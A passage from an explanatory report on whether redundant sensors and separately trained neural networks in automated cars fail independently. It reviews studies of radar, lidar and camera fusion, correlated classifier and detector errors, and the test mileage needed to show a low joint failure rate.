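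Radar scored higher in fog than in normal weather, but it did not work better in fog. Leitgeb and colleagues attribute the higher score to differences in how many cars were labelled at each distance. Scores in the same row are therefore easier to compare than scores in the same column. Infineon, which makes radar chips, supported the project and employs some of the researchers, so it has an interest in the results.

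*4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* (2026) reports a similar advantage in simulations of several vehicles sharing sensor data. In fog, a network using lidar and camera scored 33. One using radar and camera, with special treatment of the objects' measured speeds, scored 65 both in sparse fog and in fog with rain. The lidar–camera network was better in clear weather and in rain, so these results also support keeping all three sensors.

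Pedestrians are much harder for radar to detect than cars. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained RADE-Net on several types of road user, it scored 56.8 for cars but only 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles, partly because pedestrians and bicycles return weak echoes and partly because K-Radar contains few examples of them. According to *TransCAR* (2023), the older nuScenes radars missed 36% of cars and 78% of pedestrians, partly because they were mounted low on the car and covered only a narrow vertical angle.

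In Cao and colleagues' table, 37.1% of pedestrians were missed by both camera and lidar. If radar detects only 22% of pedestrians, all three sensors would miss at least 15%, even if radar detected only people the other two had missed. If radar's misses were unrelated to the others', all three would miss 29%. These estimates are rough because the radar figure comes from a different part of nuScenes and was measured before any detection network processed the data. Radar's strong results for cars in fog do not show that it can protect a pedestrian crossing in front of a car.

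Thermal cameras could help fill that gap. They record the heat that people and vehicles give off, so they don't need daylight or headlights. Grant reported in 2022 that Zoox had added them to its lidars, radars and ordinary cameras, and Magney of VSI Labs said they work well in difficult conditions. Neither gave figures for how many pedestrians thermal cameras detect that the other sensors miss. On a hot day, a person may stand out less because the road is at a similar temperature.

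### Faults that spread through fusion

*Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) distinguishes two reasons for a missed detection. The sensor may have provided no information about the object, or the algorithm may have failed to use it. A network that combines several sensors can fail in one more way, by losing an object that one of its sensors had captured well enough for a separate network to find. Comparing the raw data, a single-sensor network and the fused network on the same object shows where it was lost:

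| Usable signal from the object | Single-sensor network | Fused network | Where the object was lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Misses | Misses | Sensor |
| Yes | Misses | Misses | Detection networks |
| Yes | Finds | Misses | Fusion |

Park and colleagues came close to isolating the last case. They took the two trained lidar–radar networks, kept the parts that process lidar and radar unchanged, and added a camera. Only the camera part and the final stages that combine the sensors were trained. The AP scores for cars, with boxes seen from above and a required overlap of 0.5, were:

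| Network | Camera image | Lidar and radar only | Camera added | Camera added with reliability map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR | Clear | 77.0 | 80.2 | 80.4 |
| L4DR | Partly blocked | 78.4 | 78.1 | 82.1 |
| L4DR | Fully blocked | 59.0 | 55.6 | 59.0 |
| 3D-LRF | Clear | 68.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 |
| 3D-LRF | Partly blocked | 73.0 | 65.5 | 74.5 |
| 3D-LRF | Fully blocked | 38.8 | 30.8 | 38.4 |

Fully blocking the image did not affect the lidar and radar data, so ignoring the camera would have kept the score at 59.0 or 38.8. The fused networks scored lower because they relied on the blocked image. A fused network of this kind is a single channel, so a fault in one sensor can make it miss objects that its other sensors captured. A camera fault would not affect a separate lidar–radar channel.

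The last column shows that training can remove most of the damage. Park and colleagues added a map that gives each region of the image a reliability R between 0 and 1. The network multiplies the camera's contribution in each region by 0.2 + 0.8R, so the camera keeps a fifth of its influence where R is 0. The network learns the map by comparing what its camera and lidar–radar parts extract from the same spot. Training pushes the two to match in clear images and to differ in blocked ones.

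The comparison with lidar and radar happens only during training. On the road, the network estimates reliability from the camera image alone, so it may share the weakness of a safety monitor that relies on the camera it is checking. Giving the network a reliability map without this training lowered L4DR's overall score from 78.6 to 76.4.

A degraded lidar can cause the same problem. *4D Radar Meets LiDAR and Camera* reports that the best radar–camera network outperformed a lidar–radar network in sparse fog, and suggests that the damaged lidar data made the fusion perform worse. The better network also had a camera, which the other lacked, so this comparison is weaker evidence than Park and colleagues' experiment.

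Fusion can also fail when every sensor works correctly. *A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* gives the example of a camera that has rotated by one degree relative to the lidar. At 100 metres, their measurements of an object's position then differ by 1.75 metres, enough for the software to match a pedestrian in the image to the wrong lidar points. Later stages may not detect the error, because two sensors appear to have confirmed the combined object.

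A clock error has the same effect on a turning car. If the car turns at 20 degrees per second and the camera's timestamps are 50 milliseconds off, the two sensors again disagree by one degree. If the car requires the sensors to agree, it may then ignore a pedestrian whom both detected, because the detections appear to be in different places. A two-by-two table of separate detections would count this person as found by both, so evaluators also need to test the combined output.

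Software can allow for small misalignments by searching the area around the expected point. When Park and colleagues let L4DR search a window five image cells wide during training, its overall score rose from 80.2 to 82.0. Widening the window to seven cells lowered the score to 79.4 because the network began matching unrelated points. Misalignment has received much less attention than weather. Of the 95 publications on lidar faults that Goelles and colleagues reviewed in 2020, 46 dealt with environmental conditions and only two with mounting problems.

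### Weather limits on robotaxi service

Operators can also reduce joint misses by keeping their cars off the road in fog, heavy rain or snow, but suspending service does not show how often the sensors would have failed together. As Magney pointed out to Grant, snow also reduces tyre grip, so an automated car has to slow down even if its sensors detect everything. An operator might also stop because it has not tested enough in such weather.

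Continued service in bad weather does not prove that the sensors fail independently either, since the cars may drive more slowly and need less range. Donzella, the Warwick researcher, recommended this kind of caution in 2022, saying that even a combination of sensors could not properly support drivers in heavy rain at the time. A fleet that avoids fog also collects no data on failures in fog, so a good safety record would not show how its sensors perform there.

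A fleet's own logs could supply more of the missing evidence. They show which objects the camera found and the lidar missed, and the reverse, but not which objects both missed. If the misses were independent, an operator could estimate the number of joint misses by multiplying the counts of the two kinds of disagreement and dividing by the number of objects both sensors found. For Cao and colleagues' table, this gives 8.6 × 22.4 / 37.8, or 5.1 joint misses per 100 labelled objects, but the labels show 31.2, about six times as many.

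## Do separately trained networks make the same mistakes?

Some of the joint misses that Cao and colleagues counted came from the networks, not the sensors. Researchers can study the networks alone by giving several of them the same images. Gottschalk and colleagues did this with small images, which made it practical to train every kind of pair ten times.

The experiments used two public image collections. EMNIST contains handwritten letters in 26 classes, and CIFAR10 contains small colour photographs of animals and machines in ten. The networks in each pair could differ in three ways. They learned from either the same images or separate halves of the training set. They had the same architecture, or one had an extra layer. They used either the same initialiser (the method that sets a network's random starting weights) or different ones. The table shows four of the eight combinations.

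| Training data | Architecture and initialiser | EMNIST: failure correlation | EMNIST: accuracy | CIFAR10: failure correlation | CIFAR10: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Same | Different | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Separate | Same | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| Separate | Different | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

Changing the architecture or the initialiser had almost no effect on the correlation between the networks' errors. Training the networks on separate data lowered the correlation, but statistical tests still rejected independence in every case. When two networks each have an error rate of about 10% and their errors have a correlation of 0.58, the second fails on about 62% of the images the first gets wrong, compared with about 10% if their errors were independent.

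Separating the training data also did not reduce the probability that both networks fail. On EMNIST, both fail on about 6.5% of images whether or not they share training data, because networks with separate data make more mistakes, which cancels the benefit of their lower correlation. On CIFAR10, joint failures rise from about 22% to 26%. The loss of accuracy is puzzling because Gottschalk and colleagues write that they gave every network half the training data, so a network's accuracy should not depend on which data its partner learned from. If the networks with shared data actually saw more images, the comparison understates how much separate data can help.

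Both halves also came from the same collection, so they probably lacked the same unusual letters. Data from a different source might reduce the correlation further, but this experiment did not test that.

### Larger changes of architecture

*Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning* (Doran and Reif, 2020) compared networks that differ by more than an extra layer. Some were convolutional networks, which slide small filters across the image, as all of Gottschalk's did. Others were fully connected networks, which instead link every unit in one layer to every unit in the next. All were trained to read handwritten digits and tested on 10,000 images. The number of images that two networks both got wrong can be calculated from the published shares that each got right and that both got right.

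| Pair | Errors of each network | Both wrong | Same wrong digit | Both wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fully connected | 160 and 151 | 126 | 112 | 2.4 |
| Fully connected and convolutional | 160 and 42 | 25 | 19 | 0.7 |
| Two convolutional | 42 and 49 | 24 | 21 | 0.2 |

The mixed pair has a failure correlation of 0.30, compared with 0.81 for the two fully connected networks, so a large difference in architecture can make failures less correlated. But the mixed pair fails together about as often as the two convolutional networks do. Most of its advantage over the fully connected pair comes from including a more accurate network.

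When both networks were wrong, they usually gave the same wrong digit. Random choices among the nine wrong digits would have matched in about one in nine joint failures. A system that accepts an answer only when both networks agree would have accepted 19 of the mixed pair's 25 joint failures. Doran and Reif point out that most classifiers have no output for "don't know", so a network has to output some digit however strange the image is.

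Checking how confident the networks are does not reliably expose shared errors. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight equal groups by the two networks' combined uncertainty. For pairs that differed in data, architecture and initialiser, the failure correlation in the most uncertain group was 0.27 on EMNIST and 0.23 on CIFAR10. In the most confident group it was 1.0 and 0.99, so when one network was confidently wrong, the other nearly always was too. The correlation was positive in all eight groups, as Littlewood and colleagues assume in their claim limit.

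### Training networks to fail differently

Gottschalk and colleagues next tried to remove the dependence through training. Whenever one network gave a wrong answer, they penalized the other by an amount that grew with the probability it assigned to that answer. A weight λ set how much this penalty counted relative to ordinary accuracy.

A moderate penalty helped a little. At λ = 7.5, the failure correlation on EMNIST fell to about 0.5, and the accuracy of the two networks' combined answer rose by almost one percentage point from about 93.5%. At λ = 200, the correlation dropped below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from over 91% to about 72%, which outweighed the benefit of the lower correlation. Even with no correlation, two networks that are each wrong on 28% of images would both fail on 7.8% of them, more than the 6.5% for an ordinary pair.

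They also trained groups of five networks. Without any penalty, and with each network trained on its own, the mean correlation was 0.67. Each network was wrong on about 9% of the letters. The right-hand column shows what independent failures at that rate would give:

| Five separately trained networks, EMNIST | Measured | If independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least three wrong | 8% | 0.6% |
| All five wrong | 4% | 0.0006% |

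A majority vote among five networks was wrong almost as often as a single network. With a penalty of λ = 10, the share of letters on which all five failed fell from 4% to 3%. With λ = 100, it rose to 7%; one network stayed 91% accurate, but the others got worse, and the least accurate was right on only 39% of the letters. A different penalty that directly targeted the correlation made the correlation negative but improved the group's results even less.

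These networks all received the same image. As a substitute for different sensors, Gottschalk and colleagues rotated three-dimensional models of handwritten digits to five angles and trained one network on the flat projections from each angle. The mean correlation was now 0.24. All five networks failed together on 3% of the digits, compared with about 0.1% if their failures had been independent.

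The drop in correlation from 0.67 to 0.24 suggests that giving networks different input reduces shared errors more than training them differently. However, the two figures come from different image collections, and the networks were much less accurate on the rotated digits (70% to 82%). Penalizing shared errors brought no further benefit. Using different real sensors may reduce shared errors less than rotating the digits did. Cao and colleagues' camera and lidar detectors had a correlation of 0.40, probably because distance and occlusion make an object harder for both to detect, while rotating a digit hides different strokes from different networks.

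### Agreement beyond what accuracy implies

Two accurate networks agree on most images simply because both are usually right. Geirhos and colleagues introduced a measure that corrects for this, called error consistency, in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). Let c_obs be the share of images on which two classifiers are both right or both wrong. If they have error rates p_A and p_B and fail independently, the expected share is

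c_exp = (1 − p_A)(1 − p_B) + p_A·p_B.

Error consistency is the agreement beyond this, as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Two networks that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of images by chance. If they actually agree on 92%, κ is 0.10 / 0.18, or 0.56. κ equals the failure correlation r when the two error rates are equal, and is closer to zero than r when they differ. The name "error consistency" is slightly misleading, since κ also counts correct answers, but *Beyond accuracy* defends it by arguing that the few errors accurate classifiers make are the most informative cases.

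Researchers have mostly used the measure to compare networks with people. *LAION-C* (2025), a test of vision models on images unlike their training data, found values between 0.15 and 0.45. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) found that people's answers on distorted images were more consistent with each other than with those of almost any model. Because people and networks make different mistakes, there is reason to have people inspect images on which several networks agree. These results do not show, however, that a driver who has stopped watching the road would catch what the networks miss.

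At the other extreme, a developer could run one model several times and compare the answers. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested this with vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. Each model went through 300 pictures three times, and had to follow tangled paths and list eight colours in the right order. The error consistency between runs ranged from 0.64 for Kimi-K3 to 0.96 for GLM-4.6V. When two runs of the same model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong list 42% to 74% of the time, although there are tens of thousands of possible lists. Running a model repeatedly therefore removes some random slips but leaves most of the errors in place.

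Models from different developers can also agree on wrong answers. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows examples in which three separately trained vision-language models gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. The models made the same error despite having different image encoders, the parts that turn pixels into features. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often this happens.

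*What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations* (2026) took images that a model got wrong, counted how many models from other families gave the same wrong answer, and then altered the images. In one set of tests, the model repeated its error in 61% of cases when at least three quarters of the other models shared it, and in 27% when at most a quarter did. In a second set, the figures were 19% and 6%. Altering an image and asking again therefore seems to help least with errors that other models share. However, the comparison did not control for confidence, and some of the shared answers may have been right and the labels wrong. Errors that few or no other models shared were also about five times as common as widely shared ones.

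### Shared pretraining

Developers usually build a large vision network by adapting a backbone, a network that has already learned general visual features from a large dataset. If two teams start from the same backbone, their networks share an origin even if the teams never exchange data or code.

Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) ran the nearest test for vision networks in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*. They trained one large "super-network" and cut eleven smaller networks out of it, each with a different depth and width. The eleven had been trained together and shared weights. None of the 165 possible groups of three improved on its best member by more than 0.04%. This is an extreme form of sharing, because teams that adapt a common backbone each train it further on their own data.

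There is more evidence for language models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same answer when both are wrong. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. The highest figure the paper singles out, 97%, was for two Llama models, one of them a vision model built on a related language model. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, which fits the idea that good models mostly fail on inputs that are hard for all of them. However, company, architecture, size and accuracy explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in agreement between pairs, so a developer who picks two models from different companies still has to measure how much their errors overlap.

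### Object detectors in a simulator

Object detection differs from classification because one image can contain many objects. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) proposes two measures for groups of detectors. Both start from a list, for each image, of the real objects and every false detection made by any detector. A detector is right about a false detection if it did not make it. Coverage is the share of the list on which at least one detector is right, and certainty is the share on which all of them are. Both measures are averaged over all images.

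Suppose an image shows a person, a bicycle and a dog. Two detectors both find the person, only one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog. Coverage, the share of objects found by at least one detector, is 2/3, and certainty, the share found by both, is 1/3. Nagao and Machida treat coverage as the best result any way of combining the detectors could reach, and certainty as the worst.

The study tested seven detectors on 2,000 images from one town in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that supplies the correct boxes automatically. A predicted box had to overlap the correct one by at least 0.5 to count as correct. The study reports both measures for all 21 pairs of detectors, which is enough for a rough test of whether their errors are independent.

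S is the share of the list on which both detectors are wrong (1 − coverage), and U is the share on which at least one is wrong (1 − certainty). The two detectors' individual error shares add up to S + U. If the detectors failed independently, S would equal the product of those two shares. A product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so S would be at most ((S + U)/2)².

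| Pair | Both wrong (S) | At least one wrong (U) | Most that independence allows for S | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS and SSD | 0.071 | 0.322 | 0.039 | 1.8 |
| FCOS and RetinaNet | 0.087 | 0.251 | 0.028 | 3.0 |
| RetinaNet and YOLOv8n | 0.100 | 0.239 | 0.029 | 3.5 |
| YOLOv5n and YOLOv11n | 0.151 | 0.255 | 0.041 | 3.7 |
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 0.145 | 0.232 | 0.036 | 4.1 |

All 21 pairs exceed the limit. The first and last rows show the extremes, which correspond to failure correlations of at least 0.20 for FCOS and SSD and at least 0.72 for YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n. The three YOLO detectors are successive designs from one developer, and their errors overlap strongly. By this estimate, FCOS's errors overlap most with those of RetinaNet, which uses the same type of backbone. But RetinaNet's errors overlap even more with those of the YOLO models, which have different backbones, so backbone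 type alone doesn't explain the pattern.

The calculation is rough for two reasons. The scores are averages over images, and if some images are hard for both detectors, S can exceed the limit even when the detectors fail independently within each image. The measures also combine missed and false detections, which can make a bad detector look useful. Suppose two detectors both miss the same 2 of 10 objects and report no false detections. Their coverage is 0.8. If one of them also reports ten false detections that the other does not, the list grows to 20 entries, both are still wrong on only 2, and coverage rises to 0.9. FCOS and SSD have the highest coverage of any pair but nearly the lowest certainty, so false detections may account for part of their coverage. Separate figures for missed and false detections would show whether they do.

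Nagao and Machida also compared adding a different detector with adding camera views. YOLOv8n on a single camera had a coverage of 0.806. Giving it four more cameras, mounted 30 or 60 centimetres to the side, raised coverage to 0.903. Using only the original camera but adding a second detector, RT-DETR, raised coverage about as much, to 0.904.

The test may overstate the cameras' misses, though, because it scored every camera against the objects' positions in the central camera's view. If the software did not correct for the cameras' different positions, a pedestrian half a metre wide would appear shifted by more than half their width when seen from 30 centimetres to the side. The overlap would be only 0.25, so the test would record a miss even though the detector had found the pedestrian.

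Coverage measures what a perfect combination of detectors could achieve, but a car needs an actual rule for combining them. The gains in mean average precision (the AP score averaged over object types) were much smaller. RetinaNet alone scored 0.588, and the best pair scored 0.591 by accepting a report from either detector. The best group in the main comparison had four detectors and scored 0.609 when at least half had to agree. Adding a fifth detector lowered the score to 0.559. The best single model was also hard to beat by voting among Nogueira and colleagues' programs.

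For a third detector, Nagao and Machida recommend one that has low certainty in combination with each of the other two, since this indicates different behaviour. By that rule, RT-DETR was the right addition to FCOS and SSD. Adding it reduced the share of errors common to all the detectors from 0.071 to 0.054, so it covered only about a quarter of the errors that FCOS and SSD shared. The rule can also favour a detector that is worse rather than different, because certainty falls whenever a detector makes more mistakes.

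### Ensembles under image corruption

Diversity matters most when conditions are bad, and the evidence on whether it helps then is mixed. Rosales and colleagues tested twelve existing image classifiers on images with patterns of lines drawn over them. All twelve lost at least 19 percentage points of accuracy. ResNet50, a common convolutional network, dropped from 76% to 35%. Transformers, which relate all parts of an image to each other instead of working through local filters, held up better. One with 28 million parameters got 55% of the images right, compared with 40% for a convolutional network more than twice its size. The line patterns were therefore a common cause of errors in all twelve networks, although architecture affected how much accuracy each one lost.

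Rosales and colleagues then trained 14 networks of several architectures and formed all 364 groups of three. With majority voting, most groups were less accurate than their best member. One reason is that the test has 1,000 classes, so three networks can easily give three different answers, and the researchers broke such ties at random. Averaging the networks' scores worked better, but many groups were still less accurate than their best member on corrupted images. The members' average accuracy predicted a group's gain better than how much they differed.

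When a group of three different architectures got an image wrong, the members' answers were more scattered on corrupted images than on clean ones. A diversity index that is zero when all members agree rose from 0.51 on clean images to 0.77 on images with lines across them. This result is more encouraging for safety because a car could slow down when its networks disagree, even if no vote among them would recover the right answer.

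Training for diversity had limits here too. Penalising similar predictions did not make the groups more robust. Rosales and colleagues also tried rewarding three networks for relying on different pixels, but training became unstable and accuracy reached only 64%. Training the members for a balance of individual and group accuracy worked best, and helped with three of the four corruptions.

Some authors still assume independence. *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety* (deVadoss and Artzt, 2025) describes ensembles of neural networks as combining models "that make independent errors". It proposes running several AI modules in parallel and having them reach agreement using a method from distributed computing that works even if some modules send wrong or contradictory messages. The method needs 3f + 1 modules to tolerate f faulty ones, so four modules can tolerate one faulty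 module.

The arithmetic is correct, but it does not show how often more than f modules will be wrong at once. In one of deVadoss and Artzt's examples, four of a car's five modules judge an object on the road to be a plastic bag, one takes it for a person, and the car drives on. If the object is a person, four modules that share an error have outvoted the only one that is right. deVadoss and Artzt do recommend different architectures, training data and suppliers to avoid common failures. Such measures need testing, because even five separately trained networks were all wrong on 4% of the letters in the EMNIST experiments.

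### Causes and remedies

Networks can share errors for several reasons, and a remedy for one often leaves the others untouched.

| What the networks share | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Hard inputs, such as a distant or half-hidden person | A different sensor, viewpoint or moment | Conditions that are hard for both sensors |
| Training data with the same gaps | Data from other places, seasons and vehicles | Situations that neither collection contains |
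| Labels with the same errors | Separate annotators and instructions, or a reference that needs no annotator | Mistakes that most annotators make |
| A pretrained backbone | Backbones with no common ancestor | Overlap in the public data behind both |

Separate training data should ideally be additional data. Splitting one collection in half gives each network less to learn from, and the EMNIST and CIFAR10 results suggest that the loss of accuracy can cancel the benefit of separating the data. Two halves of one collection also have the same blind spots. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, found such a blind spot when they tested an automated golf cart indoors. When they put a panel with a printed picture of a car in front of the cart, the detector often reported a bed. They suspected that the white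 space around the picture caused the error, because the detector had learned from cars in other surroundings. A second detector trained on the same photographs might well have made the same mistake.

Label errors distort the measurements as well as the networks. Suppose two networks each misread 1% of images, independently of each other, and 1% of the test labels are wrong. The test will count both networks as wrong on nearly every mislabelled image. Each network will appear to fail on about 2% of images, and both will appear to fail together on about 1%. The measured failure correlation will therefore be about 0.5, even though the networks' real errors are independent. Wrong or ambiguous labels would also produce the near-perfect correlation that Gottschalk and colleagues found among confident networks, so some of the dependence they measured may come from the labels.

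Missing labels are more dangerous because they can hide shared misses, as they may in K-Radar. If annotators overlooked people sitting on the kerb in both the training and test images, two networks may even learn to ignore such people. Manually rechecking the images on which both networks fail would correct wrong labels, but it would not reveal missing ones, because missing an unlabelled person does not count as a failure.

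Retraining can also create a new shared failure. Bloomfield and colleagues trained a network to recognise attacks in computer traffic, then retrained it with more data. Its accuracy on about 170,000 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but it got 784 cases wrong that it had previously got right. At 99% accuracy it made about 1,700 errors, so nearly half were new. If a camera network changes in the same way, it may stop detecting some of the objects that the lidar misses, even though its average score has improved. Bloomfield and colleagues did not test this on a vehicle, but they saw the same kind of new errors in groups of networks.

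## Can testing show that two channels are independent?

If a system fails with probability q on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − q)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−qn). This drops to 5% when qn is about 3. So after n trials without a failure, a developer can claim with 95% confidence only that q is at most about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that a car's perception fails no more than once in 400 million hours takes about 1.2 billion hours of driving without a failure.

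Most of this testing would be unnecessary if the two channels failed independently. If the car is also in danger only when both fail, each channel's hourly failure probability can be as high as the square root of the target. Two channels that each fail in one hour out of 20,000 would both fail in the same hour once in 400 million hours. Testing one channel to a rate of one failure in 20,000 hours takes about 60,000 hours.

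### Intel and Mobileye's case for separate validation

Mobileye designs its automated cars around this saving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* sets a target of one accident per billion hours from hardware, software or sensing failures. The average American drives less than 300 hours a year, so recording a billion hours would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year.

The paper proposes three subsystems based on different technologies, which take a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Instead of full independence, it relies on the weaker assumption mentioned earlier. For any two subsystems,

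P(both fail) ≤ c · P(A fails) · P(B fails),

separately for missed dangers and for false alarms. If c is 1, the failures cannot be positively correlated, and a larger c allows some correlation. The majority is wrong only if at least two subsystems fail, and three subsystems form three pairs. If each fails with probability at most p, the vote misses a danger with probability at most 3cp². False alarms can add the same amount, giving 6cp² in total. With c = 1, a total of one in a billion requires a p of about 1.3 in 100,000. The paper concludes that roughly 100,000 examples would be enough to test each subsystem, instead of a billion.

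A small c is a strict requirement, because the inequality means that B fails on at most a share c·p of A's failures. With c = 10, p has to be about 4 in a million, so each subsystem would have to catch all but about 1 in 25,000 of the dangers another one misses. If it catches only 99 in 100 and p is still 1.3 in 100,000, c is about 775, and the bound on the total rises to 775 times the target.

The paper gives physical reasons to expect a modest c but no measurements. For example, bad weather affects a camera much more than a radar, while irrelevant metal objects can cause radar errors but don't affect a camera in the same way. These reasons don't cover mistakes that the networks learn from shared labels. The paper also predicts that the car will slow down in heavy fog, because an affected lidar will report that high speeds are dangerous. It does not explain how a warning from one subsystem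 could decide a vote that requires two subsystems to agree.

Mobileye now describes two subsystems, one with only cameras and one with lidar and radar. The company writes on its website that this division increases "independence", meaning that the probability of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' probabilities. This assumes full independence, with no allowance for c. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* estimates that each subsystem needs tens of thousands of hours of testing, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses the sensor data first. These figures fit the square-root rule. Mobileye's *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy* gives a smaller contrast, tens of thousands of hours instead of millions. Intel's *Mobileye AVs Now Driving with Full Sensing Suite* was more careful, describing the two subsystems as "believed to deliver" a longer average time between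 failures.

Separate subsystems can be useful even if their failures are not independent. Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, points out that a car can keep driving safely after one fails, provided that the other still works.

Mobileye has also extended the majority vote to decisions that are not yes-or-no, such as where the lane runs. A primary system proposes an answer, a guardian checks it, and a fallback system supplies another if the guardian rejects the first. Mobileye states that if each of the three fails independently with probability at most ε, the whole system fails with a probability proportional to ε². A wrong output needs two failures: a wrong primary that the guardian accepts, a wrong primary and a wrong fallback, or a wrong rejection followed by a wrong fallback. But if the guardian accepts 1% of the primary's errors however rare those errors become, the first pair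 of failures has a probability of 0.01ε, which shrinks in proportion to ε rather than ε².

According to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, Shashua presented this method in 2025 as protection against rare errors that are hard to predict or reproduce. Tests can provide less evidence of independence for these errors than for any others.

### From 1.5 trillion frames to 52 million

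Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how much labelled data a developer would need to show that a car's perception is safe enough. They started from German road traffic in 2019, which killed 3,046 people, about one for every 250 million kilometres driven. The table shows the steps of their most favourable case:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance driven per death | 250 million km |
| One labelled frame every 10 metres | 25 billion frames |
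| No failure allowed, 95% confidence (× 3) | 75 billion frames |
| Ten times as safe as human drivers (× 10) | 750 billion frames |
| Perception may cause half of the accepted risk (× 2) | 1.5 trillion frames |

Labelling these frames would cost €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's economic output that year, if each frame took five minutes and labellers earned the German minimum wage. The researchers chose several of the factors roughly, and their least favourable case needs about 15,000 times as many frames.

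In the favourable case, perception is allowed to cause one fatal accident in 5 billion kilometres. Two independent channels could each fail once in about 71,000 kilometres and still meet that limit. Gottschalk and colleagues raised the confidence for each channel to 97.5%, so that both results hold together with 95% confidence, and gave each channel its own test data. The tests would then need about 261,000 kilometres per channel, or 52 million frames for the pair. Labelling these frames at the same price per frame would cost about €40 million, which a car maker could afford.

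A small correlation removes most of the saving. With r = 0.01, the term r·p again dominates the joint failure probability, so each channel may fail at most once in 50 million kilometres, which is only 100 times as often as the pair. The test needs 15 billion frames before the adjustments for confidence and separate test data, and 37 billion after. A correlation of r limits the saving to a factor of about 1/r, however good the channels are.

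### Proving that the correlation is low

To get most of the saving, r has to be about as small as p itself, or 1 in 71,000. Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much data would show this. They used Fisher's transformation, a standard method for putting a confidence interval around a correlation. Even if the measured correlation is exactly zero, the interval extends about z/√n to either side, where z depends on the chosen confidence. Setting z/√n equal to p gives

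n = z²/p²,

and p² is the target for the whole system. With their value of 2.7 for z², the test needs 13.5 billion kilometres, or 1.35 trillion frames. The saving has practically disappeared. (Their 2.7 belongs to a one-sided limit. The two-sided interval they describe needs 3.84, which gives 1.9 trillion frames.)

Fisher's transformation suits roughly normally distributed data, but these are yes/no records with hardly any failures. In 13.5 billion kilometres, two independent channels at the permitted failure rate would each fail about 190,000 times but fail together only about 2.7 times on average. The measured correlation would depend on whether there were, say, one, three or six joint failures, and a symmetrical bell curve describes such small counts badly.

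Counting joint failures avoids the transformation. If n kilometres pass without a joint failure, its probability is at most about 3/n per kilometre. Lowering this bound to one in 5 billion takes 15 billion kilometres, or 1.5 trillion frames. This is the same as the direct test, because the system fails only when both channels do. A developer who wanted to show only that r is no larger than p would need half as much data, but the pair might then fail twice as often as the target allows. A single joint failure would raise the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

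Most of the driving is needed because channel B's ability to catch A's failures is tested only when A fails. Suppose both channels record the same 522,000 kilometres, the distance covered by the 52 million frames. At the permitted rate, A would fail about seven times. Even if B worked every time, the developer could conclude only that B fails on no more than about 40% of A's failures. That figure is roughly the correlation between Cao and colleagues' camera and lidar detectors.

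Showing that two channels are dependent takes much less data. If the correlation were 0.4, about three of A's seven failures would be joint failures. Under independence, the chance of seeing any joint failures in that distance is about 1 in 10,000, so a single one would be strong evidence against independence.

### Test hours for dependent sensors

Berk, Kroll and colleagues calculated how much test driving redundant sensors need if their errors are correlated (*Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, 2017). Their example allows one safety-relevant perception error in 10 million hours.

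In Bayesian statistics, a probability distribution describes what is known about the error rate, and test results update it. Berk and colleagues start from a standard distribution meant to express ignorance. After x errors in t hours, the updated distribution is a gamma distribution with parameters x + 0.5 and t. If there were no errors, the error rate has a 95% probability of being below 1.92/t. Showing that a single sensor's rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour therefore takes 19.2 million hours without an error, or about 2,200 years of continuous driving. The 3/n rule gives 30 million hours, and the difference comes entirely from the starting distribution.

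The researchers then consider three sensors that decide by majority vote. They assume that all three have the same error rate, that every pair has the same correlation, and that missed and false detections count as one kind of error. The vote stands in for the more complicated software that combines sensors in real cars. Their model gives the following test requirements, with the rows for 0.01 and 0.4 calculated here from the same formula:

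| Correlation between sensors | Each sensor may make one error in | Hours each sensor must run without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 hours | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 3,100 hours | 5,900 |
| 0.01 | 300,000 hours | 570,000 |
| 0.4 | 7.4 million hours | 14 million |
| 1 | 10 million hours | 19.2 million |

Even a correlation of 0.0001 increases the required testing almost 150-fold, to 5,900 hours, which is still feasible. At a correlation of 0.4, however, using three sensors instead of one reduces the required testing by only about a quarter.

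Berk and colleagues also warn that a correlation of 1 in 100,000 can make the three-sensor system's error rate about seven million times higher than if the sensors erred independently. But this comparison assumes that each sensor already meets the target alone, and the system's error rate would still be less than 1/30,000 of the target.

This method takes the correlation as an input. Berk and colleagues expected that showing it to be low would probably require more testing, and left the question of how much more to later research. A Bayesian analysis could treat the correlation as another unknown, but a test with few or no joint failures would hardly change the engineers' prior beliefs about it.

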